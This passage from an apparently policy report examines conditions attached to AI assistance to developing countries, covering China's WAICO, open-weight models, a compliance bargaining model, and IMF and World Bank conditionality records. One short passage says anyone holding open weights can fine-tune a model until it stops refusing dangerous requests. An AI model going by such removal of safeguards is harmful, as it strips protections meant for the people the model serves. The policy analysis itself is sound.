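The Chinese, Russian and Kazakh governments' summaries of the agreement mention no duty to test AI models, report incidents, buy Chinese equipment or support China's positions elsewhere. Such a duty would be hard to hide in a treaty that 38 governments have signed. The closest thing to a restriction appears in Kazakhstan's summary of the draft, published in Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, where the work on governance, standards and safe development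 is limited to civilian purposes. This seems to define what WAICO works on, excluding military AI, more than it commits members to anything.

WAICO could ask for more later. Its Council makes the decisions, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, so the Council could adopt standards on testing or data. Even advisory standards could have some effect. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* argues that the organisation can shape the use of AI without formal authority. A small country with no standards body of its own might well copy WAICO's standards into its procurement rules, particularly if its officials had learned them on a Chinese training course.

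Joining WAICO also does not appear to be a condition of the other offers. Xi offered application centres to whole regional groups, including ASEAN, whose members include the Philippines, which has signed Pax Silica and was not a WAICO founder. The July offers as announced carry no explicit conditions, so they are unconditional under the definition that Guillaumont and colleagues use. The announcements do not rule out conditions that a Chinese company or bank might write into the contract for a particular data centre.

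### Terms that come with the technology

An offer with no written conditions can still limit what a government does afterwards. Basu, who is critical of China's aims, argues that this has happened with Chinese digital infrastructure. Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips, supplies critical parts of the AI systems of several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America. Basu believes this gives Beijing leverage over how those countries use the equipment and which standards apply to it.

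The leverage comes from the cost of switching suppliers, which also ties buyers to American companies. Software written for one maker's chips usually needs reworking for another's, so a ministry that accepts a cheap first installation may buy the second from the same company, even without having promised to. To avoid this, a recipient has to insist on equipment and data formats that it can keep using if it changes suppliers, whichever country it buys from.

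The possible loss of data is a more serious worry, though the evidence for it is weaker. Basu refers to allegations that Chinese equipment contained backdoors that spies could use for hidden access, but describes no particular case. If the allegations are true, buyers are giving up information they never agreed to share. This is in one way worse than a stated condition, because a government cannot negotiate over a term it does not know about.

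He also warns that a Chinese language model might censor material on subjects such as the right to protest, wherever people use it. Some governments would object and others would be pleased. The recipient government hasn't promised anything in either case, but its citizens may get a narrower range of answers than they would from another model.

The remaining concern is diplomatic, as Basu expects China to build agreement among WAICO's members and then use it to coordinate their positions at the UN. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, openly urges the BRICS countries to act together on AI rules so that rich countries do not monopolise them. But persuading members is different from threatening to withdraw help if they vote against China's wishes, and neither work documents such a threat over AI.

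Basu doubts that developing countries will adopt China's vision wholesale. He wrote in May 2026 that they had not backed its proposed institutions, but two months later 29 governments signed up to one of them, WAICO. Their reasons seem to have been practical. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, told Interfax that membership would help promote Russian technology in foreign markets. Kazakhstan's president proposed that his country host WAICO's Central Asian office.

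### China's case against conditions

In his July speech, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI, and to oppose any state that puts its own security above that of others. Zhou Haibing, the NDRC's deputy head, said in June that China rejected "closed and exclusive development models" and technological monopolies, and that it supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI (Zhao 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*).

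In these statements, China is in effect arguing about who should make the rules. It objects that the supplier writes a security condition to protect its own lead, decides whether the recipient has met it and can change it at will, while the recipient has no say at any stage. On this view, rules would be more legitimate if they came from a body in which every country has a seat. Jiang also argues that rich countries first agree on "high-standard" rules among themselves, then use industrial alliances and economic influence to press them on everyone else, and that their discussions rarely touch on helping poorer countries build digital capacity.

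China has a commercial interest in this argument, because the restrictions that Xi criticises also keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. But the argument is fairly accurate about American policy since January 2025. Malaysia, for example, had no part in the decisions that kept changing its access to chips.

The argument is weaker against safety commitments, which mainly protect the recipient's own citizens. A government could still object that it should make the decision, not a foreign supplier, but it could hardly claim that a requirement to test medical models exists to protect the supplier's lead.

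Chinese leaders acknowledge the risks of AI. Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, according to The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play*, and he promised that China would improve its laws, standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI safe and controllable. WAICO's aims also include safety. But China does not make help depend on a recipient's safety measures, at least in these offers. Members are supposed to work out common approaches together.

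At the same conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a more specific request. According to Caixin Global, he urged countries to recognise one another's standards for testing models, identifying risks and deciding who is liable for harm. If WAICO's Council adopted such standards and members put them into law, governments would have made safety commitments without a supplier offering assistance in return. They might keep these commitments more willingly because they had helped to write them. But a government that found testing too expensive could ignore the standards and still keep its training places and weather warnings.

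### Why open weights can hardly carry a condition

Part of the Chinese offer comes without enforceable conditions because several leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their models. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it called the world's largest open-source model, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion.

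To enforce a condition, a supplier has to find out that the recipient has broken it and then take something away. Releasing a model's weights openly makes both difficult. Anyone can download the weights and run them offline, where the developer cannot see how they are used. The developer also cannot delete the copies. It can sue a company for breaking a licence that forbids certain uses, but a lawsuit against a foreign ministry, probably in that country's own courts, is a weak threat.

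Withholding the next model does not work well either, because the government that broke the licence can download any model the developer publishes openly, and ending open publication would punish every other user as well. Safeguards inside the model are no substitute, because anyone who holds the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. They can remove political censorship the same way, so open release weakens Beijing's control over content as well as any safety condition.

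A supplier can still set conditions on the hardware. Free weights remove the model supplier's leverage but increase that of whoever owns the chips. Kimi K3 needs about 1,400 gigabytes of memory when compressed to half a byte per parameter, which is common. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so holding the model takes at least 18 of them, and handling users' requests takes more memory. Under the US rule of November 2026, an exporter generally needs a licence to send such chips to an Indonesian company. A user without the hardware can run a smaller model or pay a company to run the large one, but that company may cut off the service.

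### How much China can supply

Models are the strongest part of China's offer. Ng and Chan reported that Chinese open models have a reputation in developing countries for being attractive and often cheaper than American models, which are mostly closed. A health ministry that dislikes the terms of an American model can immediately download a Chinese one without permission from either government.

China is also well established in digital infrastructure. Under its Digital Silk Road initiative, it has exported mobile networks and facial-recognition systems to several continents, and Basu acknowledges that Chinese companies' offers are often cheaper and quicker to deploy than Western ones. China's AI industry is large. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) values the country's core AI industries in 2025 at over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175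 billion) and puts the number of AI companies at more than 6,200. These figures cover the whole industry, though, and give little indication of how much it can spare for customers abroad.

Chips are the greatest uncertainty. Huawei exhibited a powerful AI computing system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, at the July conference, but that doesn't show it can make enough for export as well as for China. There are some signs that it can't. Chinese companies have been renting American chips in data centres abroad, which they would have less reason to do if Huawei could meet their needs at home. They may have had other motives, such as being close to foreign customers or having software already written for Nvidia's chips.

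At the conference, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Xi's pledges, as listed by Ng and Chan and by Caixin Global, include no quantity of chips and no sum of money for data centres. A country that obtained Huawei's Ascend chips might also risk losing access to American technology, given the US guidance of May 2025 on using them.

A recipient's bargaining position therefore depends on what it wants. If it needs a capable language model and some training for its officials, China offers both with hardly any conditions, so an American or European supplier that demanded safety commitments for the same help would probably get none. If it wants tens of thousands of advanced chips and refuses American terms, it could have to wait a long time for Chinese chips.

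Many governments would rather deal with both China and the United States. Brazil and Indonesia are founders of WAICO and are also on the American licence list of November 2026. Malaysia is on the list too, and 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* names it as a founder. The overlap does not show that membership led to the listing. The US Commerce Department cited the risk of diversion. Singapore and Thailand are on the list although neither was a founder, while Kenya was a founder and is not on it. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia had joined WAICO four months before the list appeared, so the new licence requirement cannot have been their reason for joining.

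## When a recipient accepts a condition and when it keeps it

A government that can buy from both American and Chinese suppliers first decides whether to sign a conditional agreement and later, perhaps with half the chips already running, decides whether to do what it promised. Different considerations matter each time, so a supplier can easily get a signature without getting compliance.

### A small model of the bargain

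The following model is an illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real deal. V is the value of the assistance to the recipient, c is what the condition costs it, and W is its outside option, the best deal it can get if it refuses. All three are in the same unit, say millions of dollars, and c includes political trouble as well as money. A recipient that means to comply accepts if

V − c ≥ W

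Bourguignon and Gunning (2016) survey research on aid in *Foreign Aid and Governance*. In their model, a government accepts conditions only if it ends up at least as well off as at some "reservation level".

After signing, the recipient weighs the cost of complying against the risk of not complying. Let d be the chance that the supplier detects a breach, q the chance that it then cuts off the assistance, and s the share of V still to come. The recipient complies if

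d × q × s × V ≥ c

The left-hand side is the expected loss from a breach. Suppose that V is 100, c is 20, half the assistance is still to come (s = 0.5) and the supplier detects four breaches in five (d = 0.8). If the recipient puts the chance of a cut-off after detection at 0.3 (q = 0.3), it expects to lose 0.8 × 0.3 × 50 = 12 by breaching and 20 by complying. So it signs and breaches, expecting to end up with 88 instead of 80. It would comply only if q were at least 0.5.

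Now suppose a rival offers assistance worth 85 with no conditions. A government that intends to comply would get only 80 from the first supplier, so it accepts the rival's offer, while one that intends to breach expects 88 and signs with the first supplier. The condition has therefore driven away the recipient that would have kept it. The two governments might differ only in whether their courts would hold the ministry to its promise.

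Tougher enforcement alone does not solve this problem. If q rose above 0.375, the government that meant to breach would expect less than 85 and would leave too. The supplier also has to improve its offer, either by adding 5 to V or by taking 5 off c. Either change would give a complier 85, enough to match the rival, but lowering c makes the condition easier to enforce. Compliance needs a q of 0.375 when c is 15, compared with about 0.48 when V is 105 and c is still 20.

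A rival supplier can also weaken the threat by replacing some of the assistance that is cut off after a breach. Suppose the first supplier cuts off the remaining 50 and the recipient can replace 30 of it elsewhere. The recipient then loses only 20, so its expected loss from a breach is 0.8 × q × 20, or 16q. Even a certain cutoff (q = 1) would not deter a breach, because the expected loss of 16 is still less than the cost of complying.

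A recipient can replace models more easily than thousands of advanced chips, so conditions on chip supplies have more force than conditions on model access. But chips already delivered keep running after a cut-off, whereas a supplier can stop a rented service at once.

The arithmetic leaves out pressure on the recipient from its own citizens and institutions. A model by Bourguignon and Platteau, which Bourguignon and Gunning summarise, includes it. A leader chooses what share y of the aid to divert so as to maximise

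y − θy² − γπ(by)

Here θ measures how strongly domestic institutions punish diversion, γ is the donor's penalty, b is how closely the donor monitors, and π is the chance of catching the leader, which rises with b and y. Monitoring and punishment burden the donor, so it does less of both when θ is high. It may cut back so much that diversion increases even though domestic institutions have improved. An AI supplier could make the same mistake if it withdrew its inspectors as soon as a recipient passed a good export-control law.

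### Why donors fail to cut off

So far q has been a fixed number, but it depends on what the supplier will want to do once it discovers a breach. By then the threat has already failed to deter the recipient. If carrying it out would hurt the supplier more than it helped, the recipient can work that out before signing. Economists say such a threat is not credible. Torsvik, whom Bourguignon and Gunning quote, went as far as to say that dealings between donors and governments are more realistically modelled as a "non-contractible relationship".

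One reason conditions fail is that donors care about the poor. Suppose a contract reduces aid if poverty does not fall. If poverty then rises, whether because the harvest failed or because the government neglected the poor, the donor must pay less just when it wants to pay more. A government that expects the donor to give in can ignore the condition, a problem known as the Samaritan's dilemma. *When is foreign aid policy credible* (Svensson 1997) models the result: donors give according to need, so recipients have little incentive to reduce need. The paper's preliminary statistical work was consistent with this.

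He argued that conditions could partly solve the problem if the donor could bind itself to pay more in good times than in bad. A donor that cannot do this might do better to tie its aid to projects, or to hand part of its budget to an international agency that cares less about poverty. Recipients would have reason to believe such an agency's threats, so even the poor might end up better off.

AI assistance could create a similar dilemma once public services depend on it. If a health ministry skipped the safety tests it had promised and the supplier shut down its diagnostic model, the patients the tests were meant to protect might be the first to suffer.

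Aid agencies are also under pressure to spend. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, explains that most of them decide how much to allocate to a country before they decide whether to pay it out. By then the money usually has no other use, so an official who withholds it gains nothing and may face questions about an unspent budget. Svensson cites research at Sida, the Swedish aid agency, where only 2 percent of the staff interviewed said promotions depended on how well people's past projects had performed. Many country departments did as much as 40 percent of the year's spending in the last two months.

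If this explanation is right, we would expect donors to pay out committed money whatever the recipient does. Svensson found preliminary support for this in data on 200 structural adjustment programmes, which offered money for economic reforms. The share of committed funds that donors paid out was uncorrelated with whether governments carried out the reforms. This suggests a low q, although compassion or politics could produce the same pattern.

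The pressure to spend should be weaker for scarce AI chips, because an exporter can sell a withheld shipment to another buyer. A similar pressure could arise if governments judged trade officials by the number of export deals they closed.

Political friendship is another obstacle to enforcing conditions. Bourguignon and Gunning's model leaves it out because it assumes a purely altruistic donor. Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, studied monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000. He measured a country's influence with rich patrons by the American aid it received, its membership of postcolonial organisations and its votes at the UN. The IMF suspended the programmes of influential countries more often, but for shorter periods. Stone concluded that donor governments stepped in to prevent rigorous enforcement.

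His result shows why a supplier's willingness to suspend assistance is not enough. A short suspension may deprive the recipient of only 10 of the remaining 50. Its expected loss is then just 8, even if suspension is certain once a violation is detected. The United States, for example, might hesitate to suspend AI chip exports to the UAE for long over missing incident reports, because it also wants the country's cooperation against Iran.

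### When the supplier wants the market

Companies can add to the pressure on a donor to release aid despite unmet conditions. Ravi Kanbur represented the World Bank in Ghana in 1992, when the government had not met the conditions of a loan. According to *Company influence on foreign aid disbursement* (Villanger, 2003), private firms lobbied him to release the money anyway, partly because some had government contracts and feared they would not be paid on time. The Bank then released the money.

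Villanger asked whether a government could provoke such lobbying on purpose. In his model, a recipient offers a company a contract to build a road, but only if the company gets the donor to pay despite a breach of the aid conditions. The company has influence because the donor wants it to locate a new project in the donor's country. The recipient's threat to withhold the contract is not credible if the three deal with each other only once, but it can become credible if they expect to keep dealing indefinitely. The donor may then go on paying for reforms that never happen.

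In this explanation, the donor believes that aid without the reforms is wasted, and conditions would work if the company did not intervene. The explanation therefore does not depend on compassion. Villanger sees a case for donor guarantees to companies that operate in the recipient country, presumably because an insured company has less reason to lobby. The Ghanaian case shows that companies lobbied, but not that the government planned this. Villanger points out that outsiders can hardly tell whether a government has run out of money or is withholding payment as a tactic.

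In AI exports, the supplier is often a company that wants the contract. Unlike an aid agency, which keeps its money when it stops a grant, an AI exporter that stops deliveries loses the sale, the support fees and perhaps future orders, since a buyer that rebuilds its systems around a rival's chips may never return. If the exporter's government promotes exports to win markets from China, as the US government does, cutting off the buyer would also undo what the deal was supposed to achieve.

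A supplier will still punish some breaches, mainly those that harm it directly. It suffers a loss if its chips reach a rival, but it could lose a customer by punishing a ministry for skipping tests. Within one contract, it may therefore be likely to punish breaches of the security conditions but very unlikely to punish breaches of the safety commitments. A recipient that understands this will keep the chips secure but neglect the tests.

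One counterargument is that a supplier with a large market share can make a stronger threat, because its customers find it costly to switch. But if it cut off one customer, others would see this, and those not yet dependent on the supplier might look for a different one. The threat is also more credible when an export-licensing agency decides whether to cut off supply, because the agency does not lose the sales revenue, although exporters would still lobby it against a cut-off.

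### What raises compliance

Each row of the table changes one number in the original example and keeps the others the same.

| Change to the example | Expected loss from a breach | Lowest q that secures compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40q | 0.50 |
| The supplier detects every breach | 50q | 0.40 |
| 90 of the 100 is still to come | 72q | 0.28 |
| The condition costs 10 instead of 20 | 40q | 0.25 |
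| A policy change may cut off any buyer (one chance in five) | 32q | 0.63 |
| A rival can replace 30 after a cut-off | 16q | None |

Staged delivery works by raising s. If q stays at 0.3, the supplier has to hold back at least five-sixths of the value until it has checked compliance. That may be impractical, because a tenth of a data centre is of little use and slow delivery makes the offer worth less to the buyer. The incentive to comply also ends with the last delivery. Bourguignon and Gunning recount that Kenya repeatedly promised donors it would open up to trade, did so, and then reversed the reform. Each new aid package gave the government a reason to reform, but it had a reason to reverse course once the money stopped.

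AI suppliers can prolong the incentive to comply through updates and replacement chips. They can also choose conditions that are hard to undo, since Bourguignon and Gunning conclude that conditional aid works best when it is tied to observable and irreversible measures. Removing a barred company's equipment before the chips arrive is fairly close to irreversible, while a government that promises to test models every year can stop in any year.

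A supplier is more likely to detect a broken commitment when it does not rely on the recipient's own accounts. In Uganda in the early 1990s, central government data suggested that a school grant programme, funded largely by donors, was working well. But a survey of 250 schools found that on average only 13 percent of the money had reached them in 1991–1995, according to Svensson. The government then began to publish the payments in newspapers, so that parents and head teachers could complain if the money did not arrive. By 2001 schools were receiving an average of 80 percent, and the campaign explained a significant part of the improvement. Similarly, hospital staff who know which tests their ministry has promised could report if nobody carries them out.

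The most reliable way to get compliance is to ask for something the recipient already wants, because c is then low. When donor and government agree on the aim, a condition can also serve as a commitment device. The government accepts a penalty for reversing a reform, then uses that threat to resist opponents who demand the reversal. But Bourguignon and Gunning note that this too fails unless the threat is credible, and donors have been reluctant to promise to cut off a reforming government. Their bureaucratic interests discourage it, and they would have to explain to voters why aid to a deserving country had stopped.

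A supplier can sometimes make a condition easier to keep by paying those who lose from the reform. *The failure of aid and adjustment policies in sub-Saharan Africa* uses a game-theory model to predict that governments will generally breach conditions without penalty unless somebody compensates the losers or the reforms prove effective. It cites Uganda, Mauritius and Ghana as cases where compensation, together with consistent policies on investment and exports, made donors' recommendations credible. A supplier of AI assistance might pay for the testing laboratory that it requires.

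A government may also break a promise because it lacks the staff to keep it. In *Recipient Governments' Willingness and Ability to Meet Aid Conditionality*, Morrissey (2002) separates unwillingness from inability and argues that donors should support gradual reform with information and technical help. He accepts that conditions do not secure lasting reform from unwilling governments, but he thinks strict evaluations of whether a government met each condition on time miss donors' slower influence on the direction of policy. In practice, donors enforced some conditions and overlooked others rather haphazardly. Morrissey argues that this could still work if recipients understood the minimum they had to do.

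If c is zero, the recipient keeps the condition but would probably have done so without the assistance, which is the second of Gunning's four outcomes. A supplier that wants to change behaviour therefore has to look for measures that the recipient is slightly unwilling or unable to take alone. Incident reporting may be one such measure, if the regulator wants it and the main obstacle is the cost of a reporting office.

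The recipient's estimate of q deters a breach, and a reputation for enforcement raises that estimate. The supplier therefore has to act against breaches even when a single case hardly seems worth the effort, and it must also keep supplying buyers that comply. If there is a one in five chance that a change in the supplier's policy will end deliveries to everyone, a complier can expect only 70 instead of 80. A breach then puts less at risk, because the remaining deliveries might never have come, so the required q in the table rises from 0.50 to 0.63. The frequent changes in American chip policy since January 2025 could weaken conditions in this way even if the US government punished every breach.

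Outside scrutiny can make enforcement more likely. After Norwegian media discussed how little of the money in a Tanzanian education programme was reaching schools, Norway's Auditor General investigated whether the Norwegian embassy should have kept paying. A supplier country's parliament could have the country's export agency audited in the same way.

The supplier can also arrange to benefit from withholding assistance. Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done About It?*, proposed that donors commit a sum to a group of countries and divide it according to their relative performance. Whatever one country fails to earn goes to another, so officials no longer have to choose between paying a poor performer and leaving the budget unspent. Comparing countries hit by the same shock also helps separate bad luck from lack of effort. However, recipients might collude,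 and managers at donor agencies might resist losing discretion. The scheme would work well for a shared allocation of scarce chips among several neighbouring countries, since there would always be another buyer.

Suppliers can address the two problems that rivals create by acting together. If they all attach the same condition, the recipient can't avoid it by turning to another supplier. If none of them will replace what another has cut off, the required q in the example returns to 0.5. But each supplier would prefer that the others enforce the condition, and when one cuts off a buyer, another can still sell it the missing 30.

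Aid donors have found it difficult to coordinate even when they were not competing for markets. The median recipient had 23 official donors in 2000. Donors had coordinated little until then, and Svensson infers that the costs of coordination, including political ones, may be very high. Coordination also does not always help. Bourguignon and Gunning describe a model by Torsvik in which donors who cooperate give more in total, which is good if the government passes the aid on to the poor and harmful if it does not.

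American and allied AI suppliers could agree on common terms fairly easily, but a recipient could still turn to China for whatever China can supply. China's offer is strongest in models, so terms on models would not bind recipients unless China joined in. China might have some interest in a shared rule on reporting serious incidents, but it would have none in enforcing a ban on chip sales to its own companies.

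## Paying for promised reforms: the IMF and World Bank record

The IMF and the World Bank have exchanged loans for promised reforms for more than forty years, so most of the evidence on promise-based conditionality comes from them. The World Bank's board approved the structural adjustment loan on 5 February 1980, according to Easterly (2004). Until then, aid had mostly paid for investments such as roads and dams, but an adjustment loan supported the government's general finances in return for reforms such as cutting tariffs or selling state companies. By the Bank's own evaluation, more than a third of these programmes failed, and the Bank usually paid out the money anyway.

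### From promise to payment

*Unimplementable by design?* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2021) describes how the IMF runs such a loan. IMF staff draft a programme of reforms, negotiate it with the government and send it to the Executive Board, where member governments decide whether to approve it. Approval releases the first instalment, called a tranche. Staff then review progress every three or six months, depending on the loan, and each completed review releases another tranche.

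Only some conditions are binding. The government may have to take "prior actions", such as ending a price control, before the Board approves anything. Other binding conditions set a number, such as a ceiling on government borrowing, or require a structural change, such as a privatisation. If the government misses a binding condition, the Board can waive it. Without a waiver, the review stays open and payments stop. Payments resume if the two sides agree on how to fix the programme.

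### What predicted success at the World Bank

*What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000) examines World Bank adjustment loans completed between 1980 and 1995. It uses success ratings from the Bank's evaluation department, which reports to the board, not management. The evaluators judged whether the reform had actually happened, since a government could meet many minor conditions without changing much. For 182 loans, Dollar and Svensson also had data on the country's politics and the Bank's own work.

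| | 117 successful loans | 65 failed loans |
|---|---|---|
| Democratically elected government | 50 percent | 32 percent |
| Average number of government crises during the reform | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Loan size | $160 million | $153 million |
| Staff-weeks of preparation | 141 | 128 |
| Staff-weeks of supervision | 69 | 101 |

Domestic politics predicted the result fairly well. Other things being equal, a newly elected government had about a 95 percent chance of success, against about 65 percent for an authoritarian leader who had held power for 13 years. The number of conditions and the size of the loan were almost the same in both groups.

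Staff spent far more time supervising the failures because they were trying to rescue them. To allow for this, Dollar and Svensson looked only at differences in staff time that came from factors such as a country's region and population, which did not themselves affect success. They found no sign that preparation or supervision helped. Those estimates are imprecise, so a modest benefit remains possible, but Dollar and Svensson doubted that any amount of extra effort would have turned Kenya or Zambia into a successful reformer. They concluded that donors should be selective, looking for reformers instead of trying to create them.

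The lenders paid out almost all the loans in full, whether or not governments had met the conditions. Killick (1997), cited by Guillaumont and colleagues, found that World Bank conditions had little effect on whether aid continued and a larger effect on how fast it arrived. A delay, like a short suspension, deters only breaches that benefit the government very little.

### How often IMF programmes broke down

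The IMF stops payments more readily. Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis (2022), in *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap*, found that 512 of 763 IMF programmes from 1980 to 2015, or two-thirds, were interrupted at least once over compliance. They counted a programme as interrupted if a review was more than 90 days late for a Stand-By Arrangement, the IMF's standard short-term loan, or more than 180 days late for longer programmes. Of the interrupted programmes, 221 later resumed, although Guillaumont and colleagues describe all 512 as terminated. The other 291, or 38 percent of all programmes, never resumed.

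The two-thirds figure depends heavily on how interruptions are counted. *Unimplementable by design?*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, reported 371 interruptions among 668 programmes approved from 1980 to 2009, or 56 percent. The later paper has 95 more programmes but 141 more interruptions, so the researchers must have changed the definition or the coding as well as the years covered. The share that never resumed is nearly the same in both papers, at 36 and 38 percent, so it is the safer number to quote.

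Not every interruption of an IMF programme is a broken promise. An older study of 36 programmes, summarised by Reinsberg and colleagues, found 51 interruptions. In 33 of them, the government had not carried out the agreed policies. In ten, the government itself had broken down, and in eight, it and the IMF could not agree on the next reforms.

Suspension seldom ended a country's relationship with the IMF. The average borrower had six programmes in 35 years, and Kenya, Malawi, Mauritania and Senegal had 13 each. In 30 emerging economies, permanently interrupting a programme raised the government's borrowing costs by about 3 percent, according to The Conversation's *Lots of IMF programmes are never completed because they're unworkable*. The IMF can therefore threaten a government with more than the loss of its loan. But higher borrowing costs can also send the government back to the IMF, which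 Reinsberg and colleagues call a "dependency trap".

### Too many conditions

IMF programmes with more binding structural conditions in their first year were more likely to be interrupted. The predicted chance of interruption was 40 percent for a programme with none and 89 percent for one with 43, the most in the sample. Numerical targets for the budget or the money supply made no clear difference. Reinsberg and colleagues suggest that a target lets the government choose its own means, whereas a structural condition such as privatisation hurts particular firms and officials who can resist it. Privatisation is also hard to undo, which may make governments more reluctant to start.

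This seems to conflict with Dollar and Svensson, who found no link between the number of conditions and success. But they studied a different lender, counted all conditions together, and measured a different outcome. A government can miss a review over a secondary condition and still carry out the main reform.

Some programmes included more conditions than anyone expected the government to meet. One IMF loan to Indonesia had 117, and the IMF's official historian later said everybody had recognised it was impossible to meet them all. *Unimplementable by design?* traces the excess to the IMF's internal procedure. The department that knows the country drafts the programme, other departments add conditions they care about, and staff find it easier to accept the additions than to ask senior managers to settle a dispute. The government signs because it needs the money and expects waivers. An AI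 agreement could accumulate conditions in the same way if the supplier's trade, defence and science ministries each added one.

The IMF has repeatedly promised to ask for less. In 2014 its managing director, Christine Lagarde, said of structural adjustment, "We do not do that anymore", a remark that Good Authority compared with the IMF's record. In *IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014*, Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King (2016) extracted 55,465 conditions in 131 countries from the IMF's lending archives to check whether its programmes left governments more freedom. The total fell after 2005, but structural adjustment conditions rose by 61 percent between 2008 and 2014, returning to roughly their level before the financial crisis, according to the University of Cambridge. The World Bank may have changed more. *The Evolution of World Bank Conditionality* (2020) accepts this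 criticism of the IMF but argues that the Bank has shown it can alter its conditions over time.

### Friends of the United States

Enforcement also depended on the borrower's political allies. Kilby's work, reviewed by Guillaumont and colleagues, found that World Bank payments on adjustment loans generally followed the quality of a country's economic policies, but that the conditions mattered much less for countries that voted with the United States at the UN. He and his co-authors also found signs that the United States influenced payments by the Inter-American Development Bank, and that American and Japanese interests affected payments by the Asian Development Bank.

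The IMF data do not show the same pattern. Reinsberg and colleagues found that interruptions were not related to UN voting with the United States, voting with the G7 or temporary membership of the UN Security Council. They suggest that countries friendly with the major shareholders may get easier conditions at the start and so need less leniency later. Friendship may also shorten a suspension without preventing it, as Stone found in Africa. A measure that records only whether an interruption happened would miss this effect.

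For AI, easier conditions for a favoured buyer would be harder to detect than weak enforcement, because waiving a testing requirement leaves a record, while never imposing it does not.

### When conditions helped

Policy lending has been useful in some cases, despite its poor average record. Dollar and Svensson thought it was best justified as a commitment device for governments that had already decided to reform, since it could persuade investors that the change would last. They also cite Sachs, who reviewed the major reforms of the post-war period and found that each had a committed government behind it, which aid helped to keep political support. However, a loan is a weak signal to investors if a third of the programmes fail and most of those that fail are still paid.

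Gunning gives the example of Uganda, which freed prices and the foreign-exchange market on its own initiative. Donors eased the process and contributed ideas but rarely disagreed with the government on policy. His clearest case of a condition changing a government's mind, or at least its conduct, is Mozambique. It opened its cashew market under donor pressure despite strong objections, and the market was still open when he wrote. He considered such cases fairly rare. In a World Bank study of African countries that all received large amounts of aid for reform, only Ghana, Mali and Uganda reformed successfully.

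It is still hard to separate the effect of a condition from what the government meant to do anyway. Dollar and Svensson studied only programmes that had loans, so they could not compare supported reforms with unsupported ones, and they said they had not tested whether policy lending makes reform more likely. Easterly tried to estimate the causal effect of repeated adjustment lending and found no benefit to policies or growth. That is evidence against the practice in general, but an average effect of zero could still include a few governments that the lending helped and others that used the money to delay reform.

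### Conditions on democracy and migration

Donors have also attached conditions to human rights, democracy and migration. The results are harder to interpret, partly because donors fund democracy projects in the same countries where they threaten to withdraw aid. Guillaumont and colleagues cite one study that found European sanctions worked better where the recipient depended on aid. Another found that countries received less aid per person after a coup, though not from every donor, and that the United States put its geopolitical interests before its own rules. The EU's agreement with African, Caribbean and Pacific states required dialogue and warnings before any suspension, so suspensions were rare.

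Migration agreements show that aid can also change a government's policies without achieving their aim. One study in the review found that aid led governments to make it easier for their citizens to return, but had no significant effect on the number of people moving. Under a 2016 agreement, the EU promised Turkey several billion euros to hold back refugees and take back rejected asylum seekers. Arrivals in Europe fell sharply at first, then recovered as people found more dangerous routes, and far fewer people were returned than planned. Similarly, if one country agreed to check the customers of its data centres, those customers could move to a neighbouring country.

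### Climate as the nearest precedent

When a lender asks for lower tariffs, the borrower is supposed to gain most. A condition on greenhouse gas emissions is different because a cut by any country benefits every country, which makes it what economists call a global public good. Reports of dangerous AI behaviour are partly similar, since a developer can use a report from one country to correct a system in all the others.

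Donors have rarely paid for measured cuts in emissions or given money only to governments that publish what they are doing about the climate, so researchers have hardly been able to study whether either condition works. Climate concerns mostly affect which projects donors choose. The French Development Agency no longer supports projects that run counter to the Paris climate agreement. This keeps French money out of a coal plant but doesn't stop the recipient government from building one with other funding. Likewise, a supplier that refused to finance an untested medical AI would not commit the health ministry to testing the next one.

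Poorer countries object to conditions on climate finance because rich countries caused most of the warming. They see the money as compensation for damage, and argue that a debtor has no right to tell a creditor how to spend a repayment. The argument is stronger for money that helps countries adapt to a warmer climate than for money that pays for new emissions cuts.

A developing country could reasonably make a similar objection to accepting duties to contain AI risks it did not create, since the most capable systems come from a few companies in the United States and China. The objection is weaker when the duty concerns the country's own hospitals or police. It also depends on whether the country can trace harm to foreign developers, as it can trace warming to past emissions.

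Recipients can also make the first offer. In 2007 Ecuador asked other countries for billions of dollars to leave oil in the ground beneath a part of the Amazon with great ecological value. A country with cheap electricity might ask to be paid for turning away data-centre customers who refused to identify themselves. But the payment would reward the country for threatening to admit them, and a country that had never planned to admit them could make the same threat.

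### Paying only for results

Donors can avoid paying for promises by paying after the result. The donor and the government agree in advance on a measurable result, and the donor pays only once an independent body has verified it, so it never has to recover money already spent.

Donors talk about this approach much more than they use it. The main problem is still separating performance from luck. For economic growth, Collier and his colleagues proposed a statistical correction. If a fall in export prices normally lowers a country's growth by two percentage points, the donor would add two points to the actual rate before deciding on the reward. Estimating such effects requires data from many countries over many years, which nobody has for AI incidents.

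Reforms may also take years to show results, and by then a successor may receive the reward, so the present government has little reason to take the political risk. Donors have therefore tended to measure what is available quickly. In education they often count enrolments, though enrolment is a poor measure of what pupils have learned.

A review by Dijkstra, which Guillaumont and colleagues summarise, found that payment by results suited cases where the donor and the government wanted different things, but worked poorly in fragile states and where officials lacked the capacity to deliver. It also needed independent verification and a donor that would really withhold the money.

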